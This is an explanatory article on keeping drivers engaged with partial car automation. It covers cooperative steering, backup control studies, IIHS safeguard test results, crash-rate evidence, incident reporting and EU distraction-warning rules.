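Very few people can buy a car that works this way. Mercedes-Benz had the best-known system, Drive Pilot, launched in the United States in late 2023 on the S-Class and the electric EQS. In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had temporarily scrapped it. Before the pause, Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h (59 mph) in Germany but only 60 km/h in the United States, according to Carscoops.

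TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the pause to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. Drive Pilot let drivers look away in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but they had to take over as soon as the traffic cleared, which limited the value of an expensive option. In the United States, Mercedes is instead selling the updated S-Class with a more capable Level 2 system, and it is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, as WardsAuto reported. Its customers therefore have to watch the road again, even in traffic jams.

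Other Level 3 cars have been similarly limited. Honda leased about 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021 and has since stopped making the model. BMW introduced a system that works at up to 60 km/h on the 7 Series in Germany in 2024, though it is uncertain whether buyers can still order it in late 2026. In December 2025, Chinese regulators approved two models, from Changan and Arcfox, for trials on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing, but not for general sale to private drivers.

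## Can the car be designed so that the driver keeps taking part?

Reminders, gaze timers and lockouts all respond after the driver has stopped paying attention. Designers can also change the driver's job, either by leaving the driver something to do or by giving them less to supervise. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) sorts the possible solutions into six areas and counts how many of 34 earlier publications about people supervising automation recommended each one. A publication could count towards more than one area.

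| Solution area | Example in a car | Share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Sell no system that a driver has to watch | Under about 5% |
| Reduce the amount of supervising | Regular spells of manual driving, or automation only on certain roads | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels | Shared steering, or automation that only backs up the driver | Under about 20% |
| Train and reward the driver | Courses on the system's limits, or points for good driving | About 50% |
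| Support the driver's understanding | A clear display of what the automation is doing | About 70% or more |
| Use information from the surroundings | A display of the gap to the car ahead and how fast it is closing | About 70% or more |

These shares show where researchers have looked, which may have little to do with what works in a car. Only two of the 34 publications were about cars, and the three people who sorted the publications agreed on the main solution area for only six. Avoiding the supervising role received any weight in only two of the 34, about 6%. Cabrall and colleagues attribute that low figure to their having searched for ways of "keeping" attention in supervisory control. Such a search would be unlikely to find a paper arguing that nobody should supervise.

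### Sharing the steering wheel

Cooperative steering is lane centring that lets the driver steer within the lane without switching the system off. For example, a driver passing a lorry might move towards the far side of the lane to leave more room. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes tests in which Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept helping during such a manoeuvre. Tesla's Autopilot switched off its lane centring until the driver turned it on again. GM's Super Cruise could resume by itself, but only after the driver had returned the car to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

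The override force is how hard a driver must turn the wheel before the system gives way. Lowering this force makes it easier for the driver to share the steering with the system but makes lane centring less precise, according to a 2024 study by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura that the NTSB cites.

A simple model shows why ease and precision conflict. Suppose the lane centring acts like a spring with stiffness *k*, pulling harder the further the car is from the middle of the lane:

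driver's effort = *k* × distance from the middle

drift = disturbance / *k*

In a made-up example with a stiffness of 10 newton metres per metre, the driver needs a turning force of 4 newton metres to hold the car 40 cm off-centre. A rut that pulls on the steering with 1 newton metre moves the car 10 cm. Halving the stiffness halves the driver's effort to 2 newton metres but doubles the drift to 20 cm. Real systems can correct a steady drift over time, but a system that is easier for the driver to steer against will also tend to let the road push the car further off-centre.

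The loss of precision may itself be useful. The NTSB explains the improvement in engagement by saying that drivers notice the car is not holding its line perfectly and are less inclined to rely on it. A simulator study by Price and others (2016) gives this some support, since drivers' trust changed with how closely the automation kept to the middle of the lane.

The NTSB adds that the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) point out in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that a driver with hands in lap is not sharing the steering and cannot feel the system's corrections, some of which are too small to see. A hands-free car also needs precise lane centring, because nobody is holding the wheel to correct a drift.

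The two fatal BlueCruise crashes are consistent with this limit. The system allowed cooperative steering, but neither driver was using it, and both cars were in hands-free mode. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it.

Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura work for JTEKT, a Japanese company that makes steering systems, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. They had earlier argued, in *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, that engineers first built cars that could follow a lane and considered the driver only afterwards. Another JTEKT team, Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023), proposed a power-steering control that lets the driver hold, turn and release the wheel while the automation stays on. The NTSB's summary of the 2024 study does not include how much engagement improved or how much precision the car lost,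 so it is little help to a carmaker choosing an override force.

### What owners say they would do

Mueller and colleagues looked for an effect among people who already owned these cars. In an online IIHS survey between August 2023 and March 2024, they questioned 1,260 regular users of partial automation, split almost equally between Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan (including Infiniti). They classed the Ford and Nissan systems as cooperative and the Tesla and GM systems as noncooperative.

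Participants watched three videos filmed from a car of their own make with the automation on. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, the car passed a pickup and trailer driving right on the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. After each video, participants said whether they would steer to one side of the lane and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

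The table gives the average of the two makes in each group.

| Video | Would steer to one side: cooperative | Would steer to one side: noncooperative | No hands on wheel: cooperative | No hands on wheel: noncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 22% | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| Trailer on the lane line | 38% | 30% | 6% | 9% |
| Trailer swerving | 43% | 33% | 5% | 10% |

After adjusting for how often people normally drove hands-free, the IIHS reported that owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer and 48% less likely beside the swerving one. Few owners in either group would have kept their hands off, so the absolute difference is only three to five drivers in every hundred. The absolute difference in steering is larger, at eight to ten in every hundred.

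Owners' knowledge of their systems does not explain these results. Most people in all four groups believed that their lane centring stayed on while they steered, but this was wrong for the Tesla and GM systems. The IIHS suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to keep reactivating the system afterwards. They could learn this reluctance from habit without being able to describe how the system works.

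The makes also differ in many other ways, and people who like to steer may prefer certain cars. With only two makes on each side, the survey cannot rule out either explanation, although the researchers adjusted for what people said they would do without automation. The survey also recorded only intentions, and someone watching a video at home has good reason to give the careful answer.

Most Tesla and GM owners in the survey misunderstood what happens when they steer. This counts against carmakers' reason for choosing noncooperative steering, which is that drivers should be less likely to lose track of whether the system is on if it always switches off when they steer.

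Allowing drivers to steer may not be enough to keep them taking part. Only 13% to 18% of owners in each group preferred to be involved in the steering, while about two-thirds or more preferred to leave it to the system. Mueller and colleagues suggest that drivers who never want to take part may need a system that requires them to, but they note that a straight motorway needs very little steering.

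### Automation as the backup

Another option is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation takes over only when needed. Emergency braking and lane departure prevention already work this way, but only briefly. In *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (2020), Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues tested a version that took over for longer when an eye-tracking camera detected that the driver was distracted.

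The researchers assigned 91 university students to seven groups in a desktop driving simulator. Two groups supervised an automated car, one with a hand on the wheel and one without. Four groups drove with some form of backup, and one drove without automation. Each drive lasted about 2 minutes 45 seconds, during which everyone had to remember numbers shown on a laptop beside the simulator. A fallen tree appeared in the road after about a minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two, and the automation did not react to either.

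Drivers with backup were visually distracted 54% of the time, about the same as drivers without automation (53%). Those supervising the automation were distracted 75% of the time. Supervising drivers also did not respond to 16 of 52 obstacles (31%), whereas drivers with backup failed to notice or try to avoid only 3 of 102. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the first came from recordings of the steering and brakes and the second mainly from an experimenter watching the driver.

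The collision results were much less favourable. Half of the backup drivers had a system that took control whenever they looked away for too long, and the other half had one that did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something.

| Arrangement | Time under automated control | Collisions with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Backup when the driver looks away | 56% | 12 of 52 |
| Backup when the driver looks away and there is danger | 17% | 33 of 50 |
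| No automation | 0% | 0 of 24 |

Cabrall and colleagues conclude that waiting for danger reduced unnecessary interventions without making driving less safe. They base this on measures such as time spent off the road, but the collision counts suggest that driving did become less safe. They attribute 18 of the 45 collisions to software faults. In another 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the car.

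The software faults have little bearing on the idea, but the struggle for control is a real problem with it. A programming mistake had doubled the time thresholds, so drivers had to look at the road for four seconds before the car returned control. They had about five seconds' notice of the tree, so a driver who looked up as soon as it appeared would have had about one second left to steer. A shorter threshold would help, but then the car might hand control to someone who had barely looked up. Backup that reacted to every long glance also slowed the car down, which may partly explain why those drivers hit fewer obstacles.

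Backup automation seemed to help keep cars on the road. Drivers with it spent 4% of the time partly off the road, compared with 7% for those without automation. The paper calls this difference significant but reports a *p*-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Drivers preferred the version that acted only when there was danger, rating it 6.3 out of 10 when the display showed that it was active. They rated the version that reacted to every long glance 3.9.

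The researchers led half of the drivers with the backup system to think they were driving an ordinary car, reasoning that people can't rely too much on something they don't know about. This made no measurable difference, but the drive lasted under three minutes, which is too short for drivers to learn to depend on a backup. A carmaker would also find it hard to keep the feature secret from its buyers, and Cabrall concedes in a 2019 review that such deception is arguably unethical.

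The experiment also offers some support for hands-required systems. Ten of the 13 drivers supervising with no hands on the wheel did not respond to the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on the wheel. The groups were equally distracted, so keeping a hand on the wheel may have helped drivers act without making them look up more. Two drivers in each group failed to respond to the motorcycle, which came later. The others had probably learned from the tree to expect trouble.

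### Turns at the wheel

A car could also return control to the driver at regular intervals. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after a half-hour break from watching, and a period of manual driving would interrupt the monitoring too. Cabrall and colleagues report that in a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people monitored automation better after temporarily doing the task themselves.

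The spells of manual control can't be too short. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched people between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers concluded that very short cycles were disruptive. In a simulator study by Merat and others (2014), drivers controlled the car better when it returned control on a fixed schedule than when it returned control because they had been looking away. A fixed schedule lets drivers prepare for their turn.

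Because attention fades within about half an hour, a car might prompt the driver to take manual control for five minutes in every 25. That would take away a fifth of the convenience people paid for, and no evidence yet shows that this is the right interval. Airlines face a similar choice about how often pilots should fly by hand. Every change of control is also a takeover, which can be followed by unsteady steering. A schedule would help least with drivers who decide to use a phone, since the students in the backup experiment were heavily distracted within three minutes.

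The driver could instead keep some of the decisions. In a simulator study by Lütteken, Zimmermann and Bengler (2016), the car steered and controlled its speed on a motorway but left lane changes to the driver. With game-like rewards, including points they could earn and spend, drivers cooperated more with other traffic. In a real car, confirming a lane change gives the driver a reason to check the mirrors, which is more useful than nudging the wheel so that a sensor detects their hands.

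But a driver can approve a lane change by habit, just as a train driver can reset an alerter without thinking. The request also comes when the system plans a lane change, so a stopped vehicle ahead that the system has not detected will not trigger a request.

Training has similar limits. It can reduce the vigilance decrement, though Parasuraman and Giambra (1991) found that it helped older people less. The wartime radar observers showed the decrement even though they were well trained. Carmakers also cannot put every buyer through a course.

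### Keeping to mapped roads

Geofencing uses a digital map to stop the automation from working on roads it was not designed for. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to build in such limits instead of relying on drivers to follow the manual. The NTSB considers that Ford's restriction of hands-free BlueCruise to Blue Zones benefits safety. The hands-required mode has no such restriction.

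Both fatal BlueCruise crashes still happened on roads where hands-free mode was allowed. Mapping can exclude junctions and oncoming traffic, but not a broken-down car in the middle lane. Restricting the mode to mapped roads also leaves drivers supervising on motorways, where attention is hardest to maintain over long, uneventful stretches and high speeds leave little time to regain it.

A map can also go out of date. In Philadelphia, Ford's map gave the speed limit as 55 mph, but the posted limit in the work zone was 45 mph (72 km/h). Ford's optional speed-limit feature gives priority to signs that the camera reads, but drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. Even with the feature on, the driver could have traveled through the work zone at 65 mph (105 km/h). BlueCruise did not lower its speed tolerance or check the driver more strictly there. The NTSB wants such settings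 to account for traffic and road complexity, so the restriction would depend on conditions as well as location.

### Should anyone supervise a car?

All these designs keep a person responsible for a machine that usually works. Banks and others (2018) filmed people using Autopilot on real roads and found signs of complacency and too much trust. They concluded that the person in the car is fully protected only if the driver keeps control of the steering, the speed or both, or if the car does everything. The second option means going straight to Level 4, where the car needs no human fallback within its set conditions. Level 3 would only partly solve the problem, because the driver must still take over on request.

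After trials with its own employees, Google stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take over and concentrated on cars that could drive without one. In about 2012 and 2013 it had let the employees use prototypes that drove themselves on motorways. They had agreed to keep watching the road, and cameras in the cars filmed them. Some used their phones or put on make-up, and one fell asleep, according to a 2017 account by John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project.

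Those trials were not a controlled experiment, and Waymo has a commercial interest in promoting driverless cars. But the employees knew that the system was a prototype and that cameras were recording them, and some still stopped watching the road. Ordinary owners have less reason to be careful. Cabrall and colleagues say that Ford, like Waymo, chose to skip automation that needs constant supervision, but the article they cite for Ford was about skipping Level 3. Ford later began selling BlueCruise, which does need constant supervision.

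Partial automation appeals to manufacturers mainly because they can sell it now. A supervising driver covers the situations that the car can't handle, so the system can work on far more roads than a driverless car and cost much less. It also relieves drivers of some tiring work. Customers seem to like it. In the 2024 survey, 85% to 92% of owners, depending on the make, said they would buy or lease a car with the same system again. But the survey excluded people who rarely or never used the system, and they were probably the least satisfied.

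Popularity also doesn't answer the objection, because a driver may enjoy the system most when it lets them stop paying attention. The stronger argument for improving partial automation is that many people already have it. Stopping sales would do nothing for the millions of cars already on the road, but carmakers could change how some of them behave through software updates.

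## How are engagement systems tested, and do they reduce crashes?

A software update can make a car alert its driver sooner, but showing that earlier alerts prevent crashes is much harder. Researchers use five main kinds of evidence, and they usually have less control over the conditions as the evidence gets closer to real crashes.

| Evidence | What researchers measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
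| Bench accuracy | How often software classifies gaze, eyelids or hands correctly | Whether an alert changes what the driver does |
| Driving simulator | Responses to hazards that are the same for everyone | Whether people act the same way when a crash could hurt them |
| Test track | When a real car gives its alerts, or how drivers respond to a staged hazard | How often the situation arises on ordinary roads |
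| On-road observation | Where drivers look and what they do with their hands | Whether less distraction means fewer crashes |
| Crash and claims data | Crashes per mile, or insurance claims per year | Whether the automation was on, and what caused any difference |

A system can do well on one kind of evidence and badly on another. The Mach-E's camera apparently recorded the San Antonio driver's glances accurately, but the system's timer let him keep looking back at the console.

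### When half the alerts are false

Bench accuracy can also mislead because distraction is much rarer than attention. Suppose drivers are distracted in 2% of one-minute periods. A detector catches 95% of the distracted periods (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 98% of the attentive ones (its specificity). These figures are invented. Over 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours of driving, they give the following results:

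| Driver's state | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Attentive | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |

Just over half of the alerts are false, and the driver gets roughly one true and one false alert an hour. The detector is right 97.9% of the time, slightly less often than a detector that never gave an alert, which would be right 98% of the time.

About 98% of the same detector's alerts would be correct if drivers were distracted in half of the test periods, as they might be in a laboratory, but only about 9% would be correct if drivers were distracted in 0.2% of them. Raising the specificity to 99.8% would cut the false alerts in the table from 196 to about 20, while perfect sensitivity would add only ten true alerts. A carmaker that wants drivers to take alerts seriously therefore has more to gain from reducing false alerts, although the detector usually misses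 more distracted drivers when its threshold is stricter.

### What the IIHS tester does

The most detailed public test of these safeguards in the United States is IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024). An IIHS employee drives the car in daylight on a flat, straight road with clear lane markings, at the speed limit, or at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a test track. A colleague in the passenger seat watches the traffic when the driver has to look away. Testers run nearly every test three times, and the worst result counts.

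The first tests check whether the car detects when its camera's view of the driver is blocked. The tester covers the camera with black foil, then drapes thin cheesecloth over a baseball cap to hide their face. Next, the tester looks down at the middle of the steering wheel, first moving only the eyes and then the head as well.

To check hand monitoring, the tester watches the road while holding a smartphone-sized foam block in both hands. The tester then repeats this with up to 5 lb (2.3 kg) of ankle weights strapped to the wheel to imitate the pull of a hand. In each gaze and hand test, the car has 15 seconds to alert the driver.

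A further test combines looking down with holding the block, and times the whole escalation. A good rating requires the car to meet these deadlines:

| Time since the driver disengaged | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Given two kinds of alert together, such as a message and a chime |
| 20 seconds | Added a third kind of alert or begun an emergency slowdown |
| 35 seconds | Begun an emergency slowdown |

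To earn a good rating in emergency procedures, the car must also call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. It must keep steering and controlling its speed until the driver takes over.

In the earlier example, where a car travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) approaches a stopped car 300 metres ahead, the system could meet the ten-second deadline and still alert the driver too late.

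The remaining tests check whether the car changes lanes without the driver's approval, whether it moves off by itself after a long stop, and whether it lets the driver steer within the lane. Testers also try to use the automation with the seat belt unfastened, or with emergency braking or lane departure prevention switched off.

The IIHS then adds up demerits in seven categories. A good rating in a category adds none.

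| Category | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Attention reminders | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Emergency procedures | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Automated lane change | – | – | 5 |
| Cruise control restarting after a stop | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperative steering | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety features | 10 | 30 | 50 |

A total of up to 9 is rated good overall, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and anything higher poor. The protocol does not derive the weights behind these totals from crash data, so they reflect the IIHS's judgement about what matters most.

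### The first 14 systems

In its first results, published in March 2024, the IIHS rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The table combines the IIHS category ratings with the protocol's weights. The totals include the three smaller categories, which the table leaves out.

| System and car | Monitoring | Reminders | Emergency | Safety features | Total demerits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
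| Lexus Teammate (LS) | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | 21 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link (Ariya) | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable | 45 |
| GM Super Cruise (GMC Sierra) | Poor | Good | Good | Good | 46 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 (Ariya) | Poor | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | 50 |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro (X1) | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | 65 |
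| Ford lane centring and cruise control (Mach-E) | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 70 |
| Ford BlueCruise (Mach-E) | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 73 |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Steering Assist (C-Class) | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 100 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Model 3) | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor | 110 |
| Lexus Lane Tracing Assist (LS) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal | 120 |
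| Volvo Pilot Assist (S90) | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Poor | 125 |
| Tesla Autopilot (Model 3) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 130 |
| Genesis Lane Following Assist (G90) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | 140 |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 (G90) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | 143 |

No system earned a good rating for driver monitoring. The two Ford systems came closest. According to IIHS, they issued an alert immediately when the tester covered the camera or their face, but did not detect that the tester's hands were full. Lexus Teammate gave its first paired alert after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems gave no paired alert within 15 seconds.

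Some of the differences in ratings are largely due to the scoring rules. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 would have avoided a poor rating with one fewer demerit. Super Cruise is rated good at reminding an inattentive driver but poor at monitoring, most likely because a system gets no credit for tracking the eyes or head unless it also reacts to a covered camera and a covered face.

The results apply only to the cars and software tested. Both Tesla systems ran software from before the December 2023 recall. In January 2026 the ratings page still listed only these 14 systems, so the IIHS had apparently not rated the updated version. Carmakers also don't need a good safeguard rating to win the IIHS's main awards, whose 2026 criteria cover crash tests, headlights and front crash prevention (*Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026).

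### Why BlueCruise came first in one test and poor in another

Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, ranked BlueCruise first in its 2023 comparison of partial automation systems. A few months later, the IIHS rated it poor. Consumer Reports gave credit for how well a system steers and controls speed and how easy it is to use, as well as for keeping the driver engaged, whereas the IIHS gives no credit for smooth driving.

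BlueCruise got 50 of its 73 demerits for safety features, partly because drivers could switch off emergency braking and keep using the automation. With a good rating in that category, it would have had 23 demerits, few enough for an acceptable overall rating and a place just behind Lexus Teammate. The category ratings are therefore more useful than the overall rating to a buyer comparing attention checks.

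Even the category ratings miss some important failures. The IIHS published its good rating for BlueCruise's reminders nine days after the Philadelphia crash. Its testers look down continuously, so they would not discover that a 0.2-second forward glance resets the timer, as it did in San Antonio. They also hold the foam block near the middle of the wheel, not at the top, where the Philadelphia driver probably held her phone. None of the tests counts alerts given to drivers who are watching the road, so a car with constant false alarms could still score well.

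Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol covers more kinds of inattention, including repeated short glances, drowsiness and sleep. It also applies to ordinary driving, not just to partial automation. A car needs eye or head tracking to get Euro NCAP's top safety rating, according to the NTSB. Euro NCAP relies more on evidence from manufacturers than the IIHS does. The IIHS does most of its tests itself and asks manufacturers to confirm results for systems restricted to certain roads.

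The American Automobile Association compared the two main types of sensor in 2022. Its test drivers behaved inattentively on a motorway in four cars, two with driver-facing cameras and two with steering-wheel sensors. The camera systems gave alerts sooner and were harder to fool, though drivers could still cheat them for a while. With only two cars of each type, the test can't separate the effect of the sensor from the effect of the alert timing each carmaker chose.

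### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

All these tests measure how a car responds to an inattentive driver. To find out whether partial automation prevents crashes, researchers have mostly compared cars that have it with similar cars that don't.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the IIHS's sister organisation, did this with insurance claims in 2021. It studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. The table gives the change IIHS (2024) reported in claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property, compared with cars that had none of these features.

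| Features on the car | Nissan Rogue | BMW and Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | −8% | −13% |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | No further benefit | −25% |
| The same plus lane centring (partial automation) | No further benefit | No further significant benefit |

The data behind the 25% figure cannot separate the effect of adaptive cruise control on BMW crashes from the effect of better emergency braking. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds on some models.

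Claims data also don't record the type of road or whether the automation was on. Since most claims come from places where drivers seldom use partial automation, a benefit on motorways could go unnoticed in the total. Cicchino therefore looked at police-reported crashes in 17 US states from 2013 to 2022. She focused on rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on motorways and similar roads, and used odometer readings to estimate crash rates per mile.

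At first the Nissan results looked encouraging. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had fewer motorway crashes of both kinds than Rogues with only emergency braking or lane departure prevention. Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers would rarely use the system. If ProPILOT Assist were preventing the crashes, the difference should have been much smaller there. The abstract of *Convenience or safety system?* gives the results:

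| Road | Rear-end crashes | Lane departure crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways and similar roads | −26% | −25% |
| Roads with limits of 35 mph or less | −43% | −31% |

The differences were larger on the slow roads, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the gap. Headlights may be one reason, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones, and the difference in lane departures grew to 43% on motorways in the dark. Among the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane departures.

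Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that the systems are harmless, because she knew which cars had the feature but not when drivers used it. Suppose drivers use the automation for 20% of their motorway miles and it makes crashes 15% more likely during those miles. The overall motorway crash rate would rise by only 3%, which would be hard to detect, as would a benefit of the same size.

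Other studies have found roughly similar results. Cicchino cites a 2022 comparison by Leslie and others that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise. Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving and found a smaller gap between driving with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported. More positively, LeBlanc and others (2023) found that Cadillac drivers were less likely to brake hard with Super Cruise on than when driving by hand in similar conditions. However, hard braking is only an indirect sign of crash risk, and counting it misses cases where a driver never notices a stopped car and so doesn't brake.

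The Nissan and BMW systems required hands on the wheel and date from 2019 or earlier, so newer systems may do better. IIHS officials have recently given different views on whether partial automation improves safety. Jessica Jermakian, the institute's head of vehicle research, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring that "we don't see a benefit" (Motor1, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*). In July 2026 its president, David Harkey, said that partial automation "can also have a positive safety benefit", but worried that it might encourage distraction (WTOP, *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out*, 2026). Neither article mentions a new crash study that would justify a change of view.

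### A clue from Mazda

These studies concern the automation, not the checks on the driver's attention. The closest thing to a crash study of attention monitoring is HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), which compares insurance claims for six bundles of features. The only difference between one bundle and the next simplest is Driver Attention Alert, which suggests a break when the driver seems tired or inattentive.

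Insurance claims generally fell as Mazda added crash avoidance features, by up to 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). Adding Driver Attention Alert brought no further reduction. HLDI suggests this may be because the feature works only at 41 to 86 mph (65 to 140 km/h) on roads with lane markings.

This is weak evidence against driver monitoring in general, because Mazda's feature estimates attention from the forward camera and other vehicle data and does not monitor the driver's face. The bundles also lacked lane centring, so the drivers were still steering. But the result shows why a carmaker shouldn't assume that an attention alert prevents crashes just because it seems sensible.

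### Why incident reports cannot give crash rates

Since July 2021, an NHTSA order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. It covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or leave a vehicle needing a tow.

By the end of December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. The next two manufacturers had reported 99 and 60, and Ford had reported 35. A manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about, so these counts don't establish that Teslas crash far more often. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and this was the source of 83% of its reports.

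Ford's system did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Since Ford took that long to learn of two fatal crashes, it has probably missed many less serious ones. The NTSB concludes that the database is likely to be incomplete.

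Automatic reporting may not explain the whole gap. Without the reports from its cars' own data, Tesla would still have about 415 reports, or 12 times Ford's total. Tesla may have more cars with these systems, its owners may use them more, or the systems may crash more often. The reports don't include miles driven with the automation on, so they aren't enough to tell which of these is true. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report those miles. In March 2026 the NTSB closed that request as unmet and replaced it with new ones on crash notification and data recording.

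A proper crash rate requires knowing the miles driven and which crashes to count. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, using mileage data from Waymo. The researchers read each incident description to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the incidents involving highly automated cars definitely or possibly met that standard. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The researchers warn that reading every description by hand will become impractical as incidents increase. The same method could not produce a crash rate for Level 2 cars without mileage data.

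### What would isolate the effect of monitoring?

A convincing study would compare cars that have the same automation, emergency braking and headlights but different attention checks. A carmaker could do this by sending stricter monitoring software to a random half of its cars and updating the rest a year later. Owners would not choose which version they got, so the study would avoid the problem that undermined the Nissan comparison.

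The cars would need to record when the automation was on, the type of road, every alert and the driver's response. Cars in both groups would also need to report crashes automatically, using the same definition of a crash. Researchers should compare crashes over all motorway driving as well as over automated miles, because stricter monitoring may lead some drivers to switch the automation off and drive by hand.

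A study of whether stricter monitoring prevents crashes would have to be large. Suppose cars with the older monitoring have one serious crash per million automated miles, and the stricter version prevents a fifth of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 355 million miles in each group. If each car covered 5,000 automated miles a year, that would take 71,000 cars per group for a year. The crash rate and mileage are invented, but they show why a large manufacturer could answer the question and a trial with 20 volunteers cannot.

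Deaths are too rare to study even with this design. The US death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), so a study of deaths would need roughly a hundred times as many miles.

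## What do regulators require?

Regulators have had to write rules on driver engagement without a study of that kind, and their powers differ. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. A carmaker can therefore sell a new kind of automation in the United States unless a rule forbids it, but in Europe the carmaker needs a rule or an exemption that allows it.

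### Europe's distraction warning

Since 7 July 2026, every new car in the EU has needed a system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not the car has any automation. Newly approved models have needed one since July 2024. The rule, now numbered 2023/2590, also covers vans, lorries and buses. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2023) gives the reasoning for the rule, and the accompanying *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets out the technical requirements.

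The system must switch on automatically above 20 km/h (12 mph). It times how long the driver looks into a zone low in the cabin, more than 30 degrees below eye level, which typically includes the driver's lap. At 50 km/h (31 mph) or more, it must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds of looking there, during which a car at 130 km/h (81 mph) travels about 126 metres. Below 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance. The warning must combine a visible signal with a sound or a vibration.

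The low zone leaves out the windscreen, the windows and a margin of 10 degrees around them. A driver could therefore read a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, as the Philadelphia driver probably did, without triggering a warning.

Repeated short glances may not trigger a warning either. A 50-millisecond flicker of the eyes must not reset the count of time spent looking away, but the manufacturer decides how much longer the driver has to look up to reset it. The Commission started with long looks because it considered the technology immature. It plans to adopt requirements by July 2027 that also cover intermittent and mental distraction.

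### Privacy and pointless alerts

The cabin camera is the most contentious part of the EU's 2026 safety rules, according to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver*. A camera pointed at the driver's face could in principle identify people or supply footage to a carmaker, an insurer or the police.

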